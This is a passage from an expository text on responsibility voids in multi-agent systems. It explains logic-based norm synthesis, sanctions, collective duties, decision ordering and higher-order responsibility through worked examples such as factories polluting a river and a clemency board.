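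The procedure finds a norm, or shows that none exists, in 2-EXPTIME for a permission and 3-EXPTIME for a prohibition. The bounds differ because the problem for a prohibition has one more switch between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies", and each switch can add an exponential. For a permission, the procedure must find a norm and a strategy for the favoured agents that together work whatever the others do. For a prohibition, it must find a norm such that, for every strategy of the restricted agents, the others can frustrate it.

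2-EXPTIME means that the running time is at most 2 raised to the power of 2ⁿ, where n stands for some polynomial in the size of the input. If n is 5, that is about four billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. If n is 6, it is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps, or nearly six centuries at a billion steps a second. 3-EXPTIME adds another level of exponentiation, so the limit is 65,536 steps for n = 2 and about 10⁷⁷ for n = 3.

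Both synthesis results are upper bounds. Alechina and colleagues conjecture that no method can do better in the worst case but leave the proof open. Even a proven lower bound would apply only to the hardest inputs. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) notes, for example, that synthesis for LTLf, a logic of finite sequences of events, is 2EXPTIME-complete, yet the programs for it scale well in practice.

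The bound is also far too high for the simplest objective concerning voids, that factory A can always keep the fish alive. Finding a norm together with a strategy for A amounts to finding a joint strategy for the group {0, A}, so the question is whether ⟨⟨0, A⟩⟩G¬bad is true in the accessory game. This is an ordinary ATL formula, which a program can evaluate in time polynomial in the size of that game. But the game itself can be very large. With two factories and two actions each, there are four possible prohibitions, and agent 0 can choose among 16 sets of them. With ten factories, there are 20 prohibitions and more than a million sets.

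Sometimes the better repair is to remove existing norms. A speed limit meant for everybody also slows ambulances, and in the three-day dumping cycle, lifting a ban for one factory closed the void. Alechina and colleagues remove each subset of the existing norms in turn and check whether the objective then holds. Ten norms give 1,024 subsets. They proved that norm removal is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the formula, so the worst case does take doubly exponential time. This complexity comes from allowing any ATL* formula. The void check is an ATL formula, so for voids the running time depends mainly on the number of subsets and the size of the model with all its norms.

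### Choosing an objective that closes a void

None of these papers discusses responsibility voids, but their methods apply once the designer has a suitable objective. The obvious choice is a permission for a named agent, such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G¬bad. If it is true in the start state, every path to harm begins in a state where A could have prevented it, so the system passes the one-sided check. The designer does not have to choose the agent in advance, because "A can or B can" is also a permission.

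The objective is sufficient but not necessary to rule out a void. Suppose that each day the two factories call heads or tails at the same moment to decide which gets the only key to both outlets. A gets it if the calls match, and B gets it if they differ. Neither factory can guarantee in advance that the fish will live, since the other may win the key and dump. But there is no void, because whichever factory holds the key could have kept the outlets shut and is therefore responsible if the fish die. A designer who insisted on a permanent guarantee for a named factory would needlessly reject or restrict this system.

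A prohibition can also close a void. The formula ¬⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩F bad means that the factories cannot kill the fish even by acting together, so the harm is unreachable. The formula names every agent, so no one is left to oppose the factories. This removes the extra switch, and the bound falls back to 2EXPTIME.

The designer could instead use the whole void check as the objective, which would also admit solutions like the key. That formula covers every path, the power of some agent along it, and every response by the others. Counting the switches as Alechina and colleagues do gives a bound of four stacked exponentials. The translation into strategy contexts also needs care because the check nests strategy brackets. If everybody's strategies stay fixed, the inner brackets test whether A could have saved the fish *given what B actually did*. In the original river example, with 20 kg at each factory,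 A could have done so when only A dumped, so the program would not detect that void. ATL* with strategy contexts has an operator that releases agents from their strategies. The designer has to apply it to the factories, but not to agent 0, before each inner bracket.

Closing a void never requires a norm with memory. If the harm is avoidable, a static norm can keep the system on a harmless path by leaving every agent just one legal action in each state. But such a norm would defeat the purpose of most systems. Memory matters for the second list of requirements, which covers what the system must still be able to do.

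### Two slots a day

Suppose each factory can dump 10 kg in the morning and another 10 kg in the afternoon. The factories choose simultaneously in each slot, but both see the morning's discharges before choosing for the afternoon. As before, 15 kg in one day kills the fish, so any two discharges on the same day are fatal. The river is clean again the next morning.

A day can go in 16 ways, and the fish die in 11 of them. At the start of the day, neither factory can guarantee that the fish will survive, because the other might dump twice. What happens next depends on the factories' morning choices, which are listed below in pairs, with A's choice first.

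| Morning | Fatal afternoons without a norm | Responsible | Fatal afternoons with the norm | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (1,1) | A and B | (1,1) | A and B |
| (1,0) | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | nobody | none | – |
| (0,1) | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | nobody | none | – |
| (1,1) | all four; the fish are already dead | nobody | (0,0) | A and B |

Ten of the 11 bad runs are responsibility voids. If one factory dumps in the morning, either can kill the fish by dumping in the afternoon, and neither can stop the other. If both dump in the morning, the fish die before either factory has had the power to save them. A factory can protect the fish by holding back in the afternoon only if neither dumped in the morning.

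Adding the norm that nobody may dump in the afternoon if anybody dumped in the morning leaves seven runs. Two are bad, one where both factories dump in the morning and one where both wait and then dump in the afternoon. By never dumping, each factory can now guarantee from the start of the day that the fish live. If the other dumps in the morning, the norm stops it from dumping again, and if it waits, it has only one slot left, so no more than 10 kg enters the river. Both factories are therefore responsible in both bad runs, including the one where the fish die in the morning, so the norm closes every void but leaves diffusion of responsibility.

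The state must record how much waste is already in the river, because whether the fish survive depends on it. A machine with one internal state can therefore apply this norm by reading the load. The milder rule that no *factory* may dump twice in a day would also close every void, but it would leave four bad runs instead of two. It would also require an extra label in the model for who dumped, because a norm depends on states and not actions, and after one morning discharge the load is 10 kg whoever dumped it.

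Banning A from dumping altogether also works. Only B can then dump, so the fish die only if B dumps twice, and B is responsible if they do. The river can still take 10 kg a day, as under the afternoon rule, but all of it must come from B.

Alechina, Logan and Perelli measure the cost of a norm by its highest cost in a single step or by its average cost per step. If each illegal pair costs 1, the ban on A costs 1 in every slot. The afternoon rule costs nothing in the morning and 2 in the afternoon after a discharge, so its highest cost is greater than the ban's and its average can be as high as 1. Counting prohibitions therefore gives no reason to prefer the afternoon rule. The two norms differ in the cost to A alone, which is 1 in every slot under the ban and at most 1 in every second slot under the afternoon rule.

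One advantage of the ban is that B can count on dumping 10 kg a day without killing the fish. Under the afternoon rule, neither factory can count on dumping any amount safely. If A dumps in the morning, B may do the same, and then the fish die. If A waits, B may use up the day's allowance in the morning, or both may dump in the afternoon.

A designer can ask for a norm under which each factory is able to keep the fish alive for ever *and* to discharge waste again and again. With a label for each factory's discharges, this is a permission:

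⟨⟨A⟩⟩(G¬bad ∧ GF dumped_A) ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩(G¬bad ∧ GF dumped_B)

No static norm can achieve it. Under a static norm, the same rules apply every morning that the river is clean. To be sure of a safe discharge sooner or later, A needs a plan for a single day that works whatever B does, since otherwise B's actions could happen to prevent a safe discharge every day. B needs such a plan too. But if both followed their plans on the same day, 20 kg would enter the river and the fish would die, so the two plans cannot both be safe.

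A dynamic norm with two internal states is enough. It lets factory A dump once on odd days and factory B once on even days, and makes every other discharge illegal. Each factory can then get rid of 10 kg every second day, and the fish cannot die as long as nobody can break the norm.

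## Assigning duties and attaching sanctions

A river authority cannot always physically prevent factories from dumping. It may only be able to forbid dumping and fine whoever does it anyway. Such a norm leaves the forbidden action available, so its effect depends on how the agents respond to penalties and duties.

### How a fine changes the model

*Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a sanctioning norm by three things: a formula that selects states, a set of action profiles, and a set of labels such as *fine*. If the agents choose a listed profile in a selected state, the labels become true in the next state. To build the norm into a game structure, the designer copies the states that the penalised transitions lead to, makes the labels true in the copies, and redirects the transitions there. The agents can continue from a copy as they could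 from the original.

In the paper's example, two agents each choose a or b. The system switches between two states if they choose the same letter and stays where it is otherwise. The norm fines them for failing to match. A mismatch now moves the system to a copy of its current state in which *fine* is true, and a match from that copy has the same effect as before. In the logic, this norm consists of 13 elementary changes, each of which adds a state, sets a label in one state or redirects one transition.

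On the river with 20 kg at each factory, the authority needs one norm per factory: *fine_A* becomes true whenever A dumps, and *fine_B* becomes true whenever B dumps. The profile (1,0) then leads to dead fish and a fine for A, and (1,1) leads to dead fish and two fines. Nothing else changes, so each factory still has the same two actions and neither can stop the other from killing the fish. The void check therefore still finds all three voids.

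This holds for any fine that only adds labels, however large. Each strategy in the old model has a counterpart in the new one that leads to the same states, apart from the fines. Any ATL formula that does not mention fines therefore keeps its truth value, including the void check. The fine ensures that somebody pays whenever the fish die, but it does not give anyone the power to prevent the harm.

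A sanction that takes away later actions can close a void. In the version with a morning and an afternoon slot, suppose a factory that dumps in the morning loses its licence for the afternoon. This enforces the rule that no factory may dump twice in a day, which closes every void. The sanction works because it takes effect before the harm is complete and limits what the offender can still do, whereas any sanction in the one-step river comes too late to do this.

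### What a fine can do

A fine matters once the designer assumes that agents respond to incentives. Suppose dumping saves a factory 5 units of money and neither owner cares about the fish. Without a fine, dumping is worth 5 and holding back is worth 0, whatever the other factory does, so both dump. With a fine of 8, dumping is worth −3, so each factory does best by holding back, whatever the other does. The fish then die only if a factory acts against its own interest.

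The calculation assumes that the authority catches every offender. If it catches a factory with probability *p*, the expected fine is 8*p*, which exceeds the gain of 5 only if *p* is above 62.5%. An authority that catches half of the offenders would need a fine of more than 10.

A designer could also build the assumption about incentives into the void check, by asking whether an agent can prevent the harm whatever *rational* choices the others make. Factory A can do this by holding back, since a rational B will not dump. If A dumps anyway, A is responsible. The same holds for B, so all three voids disappear. But this changes the definition of responsibility as well as the system. Under (1,1), A would be responsible because B could be expected to hold back, even though B in fact dumped.

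### Norms designed for equilibrium

Dumping is easy to analyse because each factory's best choice does not depend on the other's. In most systems, an agent's best choice depends on what others do, so designers look at Nash equilibria instead. Bulling and Dastani apply this approach to norms in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design* (2011). They write a norm as rules that define violations, such as parking without paying, and rules that set the consequences, such as a fine of 50 euros.

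An agent's preferences are a list of temporal formulas with a number beside each. A path is worth the number beside the first formula it satisfies. The numbers cannot be negative, so for factory A all values go up by 3:

- A dumps and pays no fine: 8
- A never dumps: 3
- anything else: 0

Without a norm, A can get 8 by dumping. If dumping counts as a violation and a violation leads to a fine, dumping yields 0, and A does better by holding back.

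A norm *implements* the designer's aim if every Nash equilibrium of the resulting game satisfies it, for each set of preferences that the designer considers possible. The agents may still fail to reach an equilibrium. Suppose that each factory has 10 kg, dumping still saves 5, and each pays 8 only if both dump. The fish live in both equilibria where each factory makes a definite choice, (1,0) and (0,1), but the factories have no way to tell which one to aim for. In a third equilibrium, each factory dumps at random with probability 5/8, and the fish die about 39% of the time. Bulling and Dastani's definition leaves out such random strategies.

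Sanctions in this framework can change any fact about a state, so they can do more than impose a fine. In one of the paper's examples, two agents each show heads or tails, and the designer wants to avoid the state that results when they show different sides. The sanction changes a fact in that state. The original transition then has no state to lead to, so the agents can no longer show different sides. Because this sanction works as a ban, a designer who uses one like it should run the void check again.

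Bulling and Dastani also determined the computational complexity of these problems. A norm fails if some equilibrium has a bad result, and to confirm that a strategy profile is an equilibrium, a program must rule out every profitable deviation. Checking a given norm is therefore on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts with NP and adds a switch between "there is" and "for all" at each level. Deciding whether any suitable norm exists is on the third level. *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016) reports the same levels and adds a language in which designers can write and run such systems. Both complexities are far below the doubly exponential bounds for dynamic norms, partly because agents' strategies here have no memory.

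By this definition, a norm also succeeds if the game has no equilibrium, because then no equilibrium violates the aim. Perelli showed that a designer with enough control can always ensure that an equilibrium exists. These norms disable actions and impose no fines. If the designer can disable any action, the designer can pick one run of the system and leave each agent only the action that continues it. That run is an equilibrium because no agent can deviate from it. A norm can therefore secure any result that the agents could bring about together.

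If the designer can disable only some actions, they may not succeed, and the 2EXPTIME and 3EXPTIME bounds given earlier apply to deciding whether they can. Suppose the authority can disable only A's dumping, and B's goal is to dump at least once. B can always do so, so B dumps in every equilibrium, and with 20 kg the fish die.

But disabling A's dumping does close the void, because B could have chosen not to dump. Equilibrium design and the void check therefore test different things. The table compares them for factories that gain 5 by dumping a load of any size and face a fine of 8. Each factory has 20 kg unless the table lists another amount.

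| Change | Void check | What self-interested factories do |
|---|---|---|
| none | fails | both dump, the fish die |
| fine on both | fails | neither dumps, the fish live |
| A loses "dump" | passes | B dumps, the fish die |
| A loses "dump", fine on B | passes | neither dumps, the fish live |
| both stocks fall to 10 kg, fine on B only | passes | A dumps, the fish live |

The two combined measures work better than any single measure. Limiting the actions gives somebody the power to prevent the harm, and the fine gives B a reason to use that power. Only the last measure also gets rid of some waste without killing the fish, but it treats the factories unequally because A may dump for free while B may not dump at all.

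### Dividing a collective duty

The authority can also assign duties without attaching penalties. It may be clear that the factories together ought to keep the fish alive, but less clear what each factory ought to do. Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, formalize this difference between collective and individual obligations. In their model, every action profile is either acceptable or unacceptable. One action beats another if it does at least as well whatever the others do, and better in at least one case. An agent meets its individual obligation if it chooses an action that no other action beats. A group meets its collective obligation if it chooses a joint action that no other joint action beats.

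On the original river, the only acceptable profile is (0,0), where both factories hold back. Holding back is better than dumping because it gives an acceptable result if the other factory also holds back, while dumping never does. Each factory is therefore obliged to hold back. If the group fails in its duty, at least one factory has dumped and so failed in its own duty.

This also works for the three factories with 20, 10 and 10 kg. If the two small ones kill the fish, nobody is responsible even under Naumov's broader definition. But holding back is better than dumping for each of them, so both have broken an individual obligation.

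Individual obligations are not enough when the agents must do different things. Suppose each factory has 10 kg and the group must get rid of one load while keeping the fish alive. The acceptable profiles are (1,0) and (0,1). Each factory should dump only if the other holds back, so neither action is always better. If both dump, the group fails even though each factory has met its individual obligation. The problem also arises when agents must do the same thing. In Tamminga and Hindriks's example, two swimmers, Angela and Bob, can save a drowning man if both swim or both take the dinghy, but not if they choose differently.

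Duijf's *The Logic of Responsibility Voids* (2022) uses models of this kind to identify the conditions that rule out voids under several conceptions of moral responsibility. For duties, the question is when a group's failure implies that some member failed in a duty of its own. Adopting a group plan is one way to ensure this. Tamminga and Duijf (2017), in *Collective Obligations, Group Plans and Individual Actions*, examine when a plan that the members design and adopt publicly succeeds in coordinating them. Under a plan, each agent has an obligation to do its part, which Tamminga and Hindriks call a member obligation.

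A designer can use this idea to divide a collective duty:

1. List the action profiles that fulfil the collective duty.
2. Choose a set of permitted actions for each agent, so that *every* combination of permitted actions is on the list.
3. Announce the plan, so that everybody knows it and knows that the others do.

If every agent then does something permitted, the group fulfils its duty, so a failure means that some agent departed from the plan. The plan "either (1,0) or (0,1)" fails the condition in step 2 because it permits each factory to dump and so permits (1,1). The plan "A dumps, B holds back" meets the condition. If three factories have stocks of 20, 10 and 10 kg and their only duty is to keep the fish alive, the plan can leave one of the small factories free to choose if the other two hold back.

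The designer should also make one plan for everybody instead of separate plans for overlapping groups. In another of Tamminga and Hindriks's examples, Angela and Bob can save the drowning man by swimming, while Bob and Charlotte can save him with the dinghy. The first pair ought to swim and the second ought not to, and these duties contradict each other because Bob belongs to both pairs. Tamminga and Hindriks proved that such a contradiction cannot arise between groups with no members in common, or between a group and a part of it.

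### Broken duties and counterfactual responsibility

If the agents act once, at the same time, and the acceptable profiles are exactly the harmless ones, an agent that is counterfactually responsible for a harm has also broken its individual obligation. It had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did, and that action was better than the one it chose. The reverse is not true, as the original river example shows. If duties come from a plan, or also serve another purpose such as waste disposal, an agent can be responsible without having broken any duty.

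| Stocks and duties | What happens | Counterfactually responsible | Broke a duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg each; the fish must live | only A dumps | nobody | A |
| 10 kg each; one load must go, plan tells A to dump and B to hold back | both dump | A and B | B |
| 10 kg each; one load must go, no plan | both dump | A and B | nobody |

Assigning duties does not make the ATL check pass, because duties do not change what anybody can do. It can close a void under a definition that counts lawbreakers as responsible, as Shi and Naumov's does. The last column is probably more useful to a court deciding whom to blame for the dead fish, though breaking a duty does not always make an agent blameworthy. Tamminga and Hindriks point out that the agent may have had an excuse or a justification. The column on counterfactual responsibility matters more to an engineer who wants some agent to be able to stop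 the harm.

Duties can still prevent harm if the agents take them seriously. In *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023), Parker, Grandi and Lorini consider agents that avoid plans for which they might later bear responsibility. They call an agent *actively* responsible if its actions ensured an outcome that was not inevitable from the start. On the original river, only a factory that dumps is actively responsible for the dead fish. If both factories avoid active responsibility, both hold back and the fish live, although neither factory could have guaranteed this alone.

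It matters which kind of responsibility the agents try to avoid. An agent is *passively* responsible, in Parker and colleagues' sense, if it could have avoided the outcome given what the others did. If both factories dump 20 kg, neither is passively responsible, because the other's load would have killed the fish anyway. A factory that expects the other to dump would then have no reason to hold back.

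### When some agents do not comply

Fines and duties both leave agents free to disobey. In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) distinguish three kinds of non-compliance: accidental, as when a message about the rules gets lost; deliberate and rational; and deliberate but irrational, as with a computer virus. A larger fine helps mainly with the rational kind. Bulling and Dastani's model can represent agents that sanctions do not influence, by giving them preferences that do not depend on the facts a sanction can change. Even for rational agents, Ågotnes and colleagues warn that violations may be hard to detect and that penalties may be hard to impose across national borders.

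They therefore ask how much disobedience a norm can tolerate. The conference example described sufficient groups, whose compliance is enough for the norm to achieve its purpose. They also define *necessary* groups, whose members must all comply for the norm to achieve its purpose. Testing either property is co-NP-complete in general. A program testing whether a group is sufficient may have to consider every larger group that contains it, because extra compliance can defeat some purposes.

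One test, which takes polynomial time, is enough for purposes that concern all paths, such as "the fish never die". Extra compliance only removes paths, so if the norm works when exactly this group complies, it also works when more agents do. This reasoning does not apply to the void check, which depends on what agents are able to do. In the three-day dumping cycle, for example, full compliance with a ban on day 1 brought the void back. With 20 agents, a designer may have to run the void check for more than a million groups.

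Suppose there are two factories with 20 kg each, the rule is "nobody dumps", and a factory in the complying group is certain to obey. Both factories must comply to keep the fish alive, so the group {A, B} is both necessary and sufficient. Compliance by either one is enough to close the void, since it has the same effect as removing that factory's action "dump". Ågotnes and colleagues also measure robustness by the number of agents that can disobey without defeating the norm's purpose. By that measure, no factory can disobey if the purpose is to save the fish, but one can if the purpose is to close the void.

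The compliance needs to be certain. If A merely happens to hold back because of a fine, it could still have dumped, so B never had the power to protect the fish. An authority with limited means might therefore concentrate on making one factory fully reliable, and its choice of factory affects who is responsible. When the stocks are 20, 10 and 10 kg and the large factory is the reliable one, the two small ones can kill the fish only by dumping together, and both are responsible if they do. If one of the small factories is reliable instead, only the large factory can still kill the fish, and it alone is responsible if they die.

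## Fixing the order of decisions and assigning responsibility for what remains

A river authority that can neither remove actions nor make a factory reliable may still be able to set the order in which the factories decide. Suppose factory A must decide first and publish its choice before factory B decides. Both still have 20 kg and the same two actions, and the same three profiles still kill the fish. But to guarantee a good outcome, B now needs only an action that works given what A has done, rather than one that works whatever A does, as it would if they chose simultaneously.

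Jiang and Naumov used this example to show how an order can shrink a void. If A chooses first, then under (0,1) B knows that A has held back and could save the fish by doing the same, so B is responsible. The void shrinks from three profiles to two, (1,0) and (1,1), which remain because B can no longer help once A has dumped, and A could not have protected the fish from B. In the game structure, the order adds a state in which A has held back and B has not yet chosen, and that state is not helpless. Traffic rules such as give-way signs and priority to the right similarly settle which driver must take the other's actions into account when deciding, so that an accident has a responsible driver.

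The order also determines which agent can be responsible for the pollution. When A decides first, B is responsible if it dumps after A has chosen not to, and A is never responsible. The roles are reversed if B decides first.

If the factories' stocks differ, the number of voids also depends on the order in which they decide. When three factories with 20, 10 and 10 kg choose simultaneously, all five bad profiles are voids. If the large factory decides first, as in one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, the four profiles in which it dumps remain voids. If it decides second or last, only two voids remain.

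It is better for the large factory to decide last than second. If it decides second, it escapes responsibility whenever the small factory before it has released 10 kg, an amount that kills nothing by itself. It escapes responsibility when deciding last only if both small factories have dumped, in which case the fish are already dead.

### Orders for a dance team

Fixing the order of decisions can also remove a responsibility void completely. In an example by Jiang and Naumov, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition as a team. At the opening ceremony, each team must present a woman and a man in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each have a red, a white and a blue costume. They forget to coordinate, all appear in different colours, and the organisers disqualify the team.

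This happens in 12 of the 27 possible combinations. If the dancers choose independently, nobody is responsible in any of the 12, because nobody can be sure of matching a colour they do not know. The results change once they choose in turn:

| Order | Responsible for a disqualification |
|---|---|
| all at once | nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
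| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

If Ann chooses first, Bob can match her, and if he does not, Charles still can. Both are therefore responsible if neither does. If Bob chooses first, Ann can match him, and Charles can match Ann if she does not. All three orders close the void, but only Bob, Charles, Ann does so without making two people responsible. In that order, neither man can guarantee a match, because Ann may choose another colour, while Ann can always match one of them. (Bob and Charles are interchangeable, so Charles, Bob, Ann works equally well.)

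Jiang and Naumov's proofs contain a general test for exactly one responsible agent. Two conditions must hold:

1. Every path to harm includes an agent who, at its turn, could have guaranteed a good outcome.
2. Once the earliest such agent has chosen, whatever it chose, the later agents cannot change the outcome.

The order Ann, Bob, Charles fails the second condition, because Charles can still rescue the team after Bob has picked the wrong colour. A designer who wants Mohsen and Naumov's peer oversight would prefer that order for this reason.

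Having exactly one responsible agent also concentrates power. On every path to a bad outcome, there is one agent that could have guaranteed a good outcome (the first condition) and whose choice made the bad one certain (the second). Ann is in this position because with three colours she can always find one that neither man is wearing.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, proved a related theorem that covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. If agents act in turn, each sees all earlier choices, and no outcome has two responsible agents, the system is an elected dictatorship. With only two agents, one is a dictator from the start.

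On the river with 20 kg at each factory, neither factory can guarantee that the fish live, so neither is a dictator. The theorem then implies that two agents are responsible for some outcome, which here is (0,0). Each factory could have killed the fish and did not, so they share the credit. A designer who only wants to know whom to blame can ignore diffusion of responsibility for a good outcome.

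The theorem does not cover simultaneous choices. Naumov and Tao mention a majority vote by paper ballot, which avoids diffusion without a dictator. But with three or more voters, it avoids diffusion only because no single voter can guarantee either result, so every result is a void.

### Why no order helps the clemency board

In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. Suppose both refuse, and a DNA test later shows that the prisoner was innocent. If they decide simultaneously, neither is counterfactually responsible, because neither could have prevented the execution alone. In practice the board decides first. If it refuses, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have guaranteed clemency, because the governor might have refused. If the governor decided first, the same would be true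 with the roles reversed. Jiang and Naumov conclude that neither order eliminates the responsibility void.

This clemency board case has the same structure as the river case with 20 kg at each factory, with "refuse" in place of "dump". The dance team differs because someone later can still produce a match, whatever colour the first dancer picks. In the clemency board and river cases, the agent who moves first can make the harm unavoidable before anyone has had the power to prevent it.

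When two agents each act once, fixing the order in which they act removes the responsibility void in exactly two cases. Either the second agent can correct any choice the first might make, or the first agent has an action that is safe whatever the second does. The clemency procedure meets neither condition, whichever agent acts first.

The river example passes this test in the earlier variant, where each factory has 10 kg and exactly one load must leave. If the factories choose simultaneously, neither can guarantee success, and both failures, (0,0) and (1,1), are voids. If they choose in turn, the second can guarantee success by doing the opposite of the first. Whichever factory goes second is therefore solely responsible for any failure, and the void closes. The authority no longer needs a plan that tells each factory what to do, but the factory that goes first decides which of them has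 to keep its waste.

### What an order cannot do

Fixing the order of decisions cannot remove diffusion that already exists when the agents act simultaneously. If two agents each have an action that prevents the harm whatever the others do, each can still take that action when its turn comes. For example, with 10 kg at each factory and only the fish at stake, both factories are responsible under (1,1), whichever decides first.

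By the same reasoning, anyone who is responsible for a harm when agents choose simultaneously is still responsible when they choose in order. Ordering simultaneous decisions can therefore remove responsibility voids without creating new ones, which makes it safer than granting or revoking actions.

All of this assumes that later agents know what earlier ones chose. B gains nothing from deciding after A if it doesn't learn what A did. In organisations that run many AI agents, the assumption can fail even when somebody formally has the information. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes deployments in which AI systems produce decisions faster than people can verify them. People keep the authority to approve the decisions, but nobody both authorises and understands them. More capable models or more automated testing may shift the point at which this happens, but according to the paper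 they cannot restore personal responsibility. The remaining options are to slow the rate of decisions, to share ownership of them, or to accept that the system acts autonomously and settle who is liable.

Fixing the order of decisions puts much of the responsibility on whoever decides late. A process that ends with a human signature may pass the check for responsibility voids even if the person signing has no real chance of spotting a bad decision.

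### Responsibility for the void itself

In the river example, the two profiles that the order leaves unassigned both begin with A dumping. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2024) proposed asking who is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the harm. An agent is *second-order responsible* for a harm if nobody is counterfactually responsible for it and the agent had a strategy that guaranteed, whatever the others did, that either the harm would not occur or somebody would be responsible for it.

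Factory A had such a strategy. If it had held back, B could have saved the fish and would have been responsible if they died. A is therefore second-order responsible under both (1,0) and (1,1).

Jiang and Naumov give the example of reviewing papers for a conference. If a paper is assigned to a reviewer who never reviews it, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigns the paper, no reviewer is responsible, but the committee chair is second-order responsible. If the chair falls ill and nobody has appointed a replacement, there is a second-order void.

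The definition extends to higher orders. For example, an agent is third-order responsible if nobody is responsible at the first or second order and the agent could have ruled that out. Suppose three factories, each with 20 kg, decide in the order A, B, C. The fish die in seven of the eight profiles.

| First factory to dump | Profiles | Responsible | Order | Smallest group that could have saved the fish |
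|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0,0,1) | C | first | C |
| B | (0,1,0), (0,1,1) | B | second | B and C |
| A | the four that begin with 1 | A | third | A, B and C |

If only C dumps, it could have saved the fish by holding back. If B dumps after A has held back, nobody could have guaranteed that the fish would live, because B could not rely on C, but B could have guaranteed that C would be responsible for any deaths. If A dumps, it is not second-order responsible, because B might have dumped even if A had held back, and that would also have been a void. But A could have guaranteed that somebody would be responsible for any deaths, at the first or second order.

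Jiang and Naumov proved that this always works out. If *n* agents each act once in a fixed order, and at least one profile is acceptable, then every harm has somebody responsible at order *n* or lower. Their argument starts from an acceptable profile, such as (0,0,0), and works backwards:

1. If every agent before the last has followed the profile, the last could have completed it. It is therefore responsible for any harm.
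2. If every agent before the second-to-last has followed the profile, the second-to-last could have followed it too. Any harm after that would have had a responsible agent, so the second-to-last is responsible at the second order, unless somebody is already responsible at the first.
3. Each step back towards the first agent adds at most one order.

The number *n* cannot be lowered in general, since *n* factories with 20 kg each need all *n* orders. Fewer are sometimes enough. For example, with stocks of 20, 10 and 10 kg and the large factory first, two orders cover everything.

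The theorem depends on the agents acting in turn. If A and B choose simultaneously, neither can rule out a void, because the other may dump regardless. Nobody is then second-order responsible, and higher orders do not help either.

Shi had earlier proved a weaker bound for a wider class of systems, in which the same agent may act several times. If the process has *N* possible outcomes and the harm is avoidable, every harmful outcome is assigned by order *N* − 1, because at most *N* − 1 outcomes are harmful and each further order assigns at least one more of them. The bound is order 7 instead of 3 for the three factories, which have eight outcomes, and 1,023 instead of 10 for ten factories.

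### Does this repair anything?

One objection is that higher-order responsibility changes the standard but not the system. The ATL check still fails on the ordered river, and no factory is any more able to protect the fish. The theorem also guarantees a responsible agent whenever the harm was avoidable, so a designer who counted responsibility of every order would have to approve a river with a hundred factories, any one of which could kill the fish.

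Shi would reply that when nobody is responsible for a harm, higher-order responsibility often lies with the managers or rule-makers who should have organised the work differently. A first-order void often means that managers have not made anyone accountable for the tasks they assigned, and a second-order void often means that the leadership never gave managers the means to do so.

Shi's main example comes from Montana, where Barry Beach was serving 100 years for murder. Doubts about the evidence had made the case controversial. In 2014 his attorney petitioned for clemency, which required the support of both a state board and the governor. The governor favoured release, but the board had made clear it would refuse. In December, a bill in the state legislature proposed to let the governor grant clemency regardless of the board's decision.

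If the legislature had rejected the bill and the board had then refused, nobody would have been counterfactually responsible for keeping Beach in prison. Neither the legislature nor the board could have guaranteed his release, because the governor might have declined. The governor would not have been responsible either, having had no chance to decide. The legislature could have prevented this responsibility void by passing the bill, because the governor would then have been responsible for any refusal. The state's House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the governor granted clemency that November.

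The reply is convincing in this case because the legislature set the rules. It is less convincing on the river, where A organises nothing, and calling A second-order responsible adds little to saying that A dumped enough waste to kill the fish. Naumov's broader definition, which also counts agents whose actions made the harm unavoidable, identifies the same factory in every row of the table. The two approaches differ in Montana. The broader definition would count the board if it refused, because its refusal would have made continued imprisonment unavoidable, while second-order responsibility also reaches the legislature.

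The board would also have had higher-order responsibility, because it could have ruled out the void by recommending clemency and leaving the decision to the governor. Such responsibility can therefore be diffuse too.

Shi also considers agents whom it makes little sense to hold responsible, such as young children or autonomous machines. One can then ask who is responsible for such an agent being responsible, for instance a guardian or a designer. The formal version of this idea can give odd results. If the board recommends clemency and the governor refuses it, the board counts as responsible for the governor's responsibility because it could have refused first, even though Beach would have stayed in prison either way.

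Second-order responsibility is most useful to a designer for finding a further repair. Suppose each agent acts once, in turn, and one of them is second-order responsible for a void. The designer can require that agent, in that situation, to take the action that would have ruled out the void. This closes the void, because any harm that can still follow has a responsible agent. The responsible agent is not the restricted one, which could not guarantee a good outcome even before the restriction. It is another agent, and it stays responsible because restricting one agent never weakens what the others can guarantee.

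In the river example, this means forbidding A to dump, which leaves B responsible. With three factories of 20 kg each, the designer must restrict both A and B before C becomes responsible for every remaining harm. The order of responsibility roughly indicates how far the system is from passing the void check, but the computation gets harder with each further order.

### Blaming the smallest capable group

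The main alternative is to blame the smallest group that could have prevented the harm by acting together, as Yazdanpanah and colleagues do. Such a group exists whenever the harm was avoidable, because all the agents together could have prevented it. Unlike higher-order responsibility, this approach also works when the agents act simultaneously.

Jiang and Naumov compare the two approaches in the case where A holds back and then B and C both dump. The smallest group that could have prevented the outcome is B and C, who could have agreed to hold back, so each can blame the other. Only B is second-order responsible, which avoids this circular blame.

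The contrast is sharper under (0,1,0), where C does not dump. The group is still B and C, because B could not have guaranteed the fish's survival without C's cooperation. The same happens with two factories if A dumps and B does not. Under the Shapley value, B then bears half of the responsibility although it did nothing wrong, while second-order responsibility falls on A alone.

Group responsibility can also show a designer which agents would need to coordinate. In the three-lakes example, where Mohsen and Naumov have factories F1, F2 and F3 dump in that order, six of the eight possible outcomes are harmful. F3 is responsible for two of them, and the other four are voids. The smallest group that could have prevented the harm is F2 and F3, and merging them closes the void. F2 alone is second-order responsible because it could always have left F3 a safe lake. Requiring F2 to do so also closes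 the void and lets the two factories keep separate owners.

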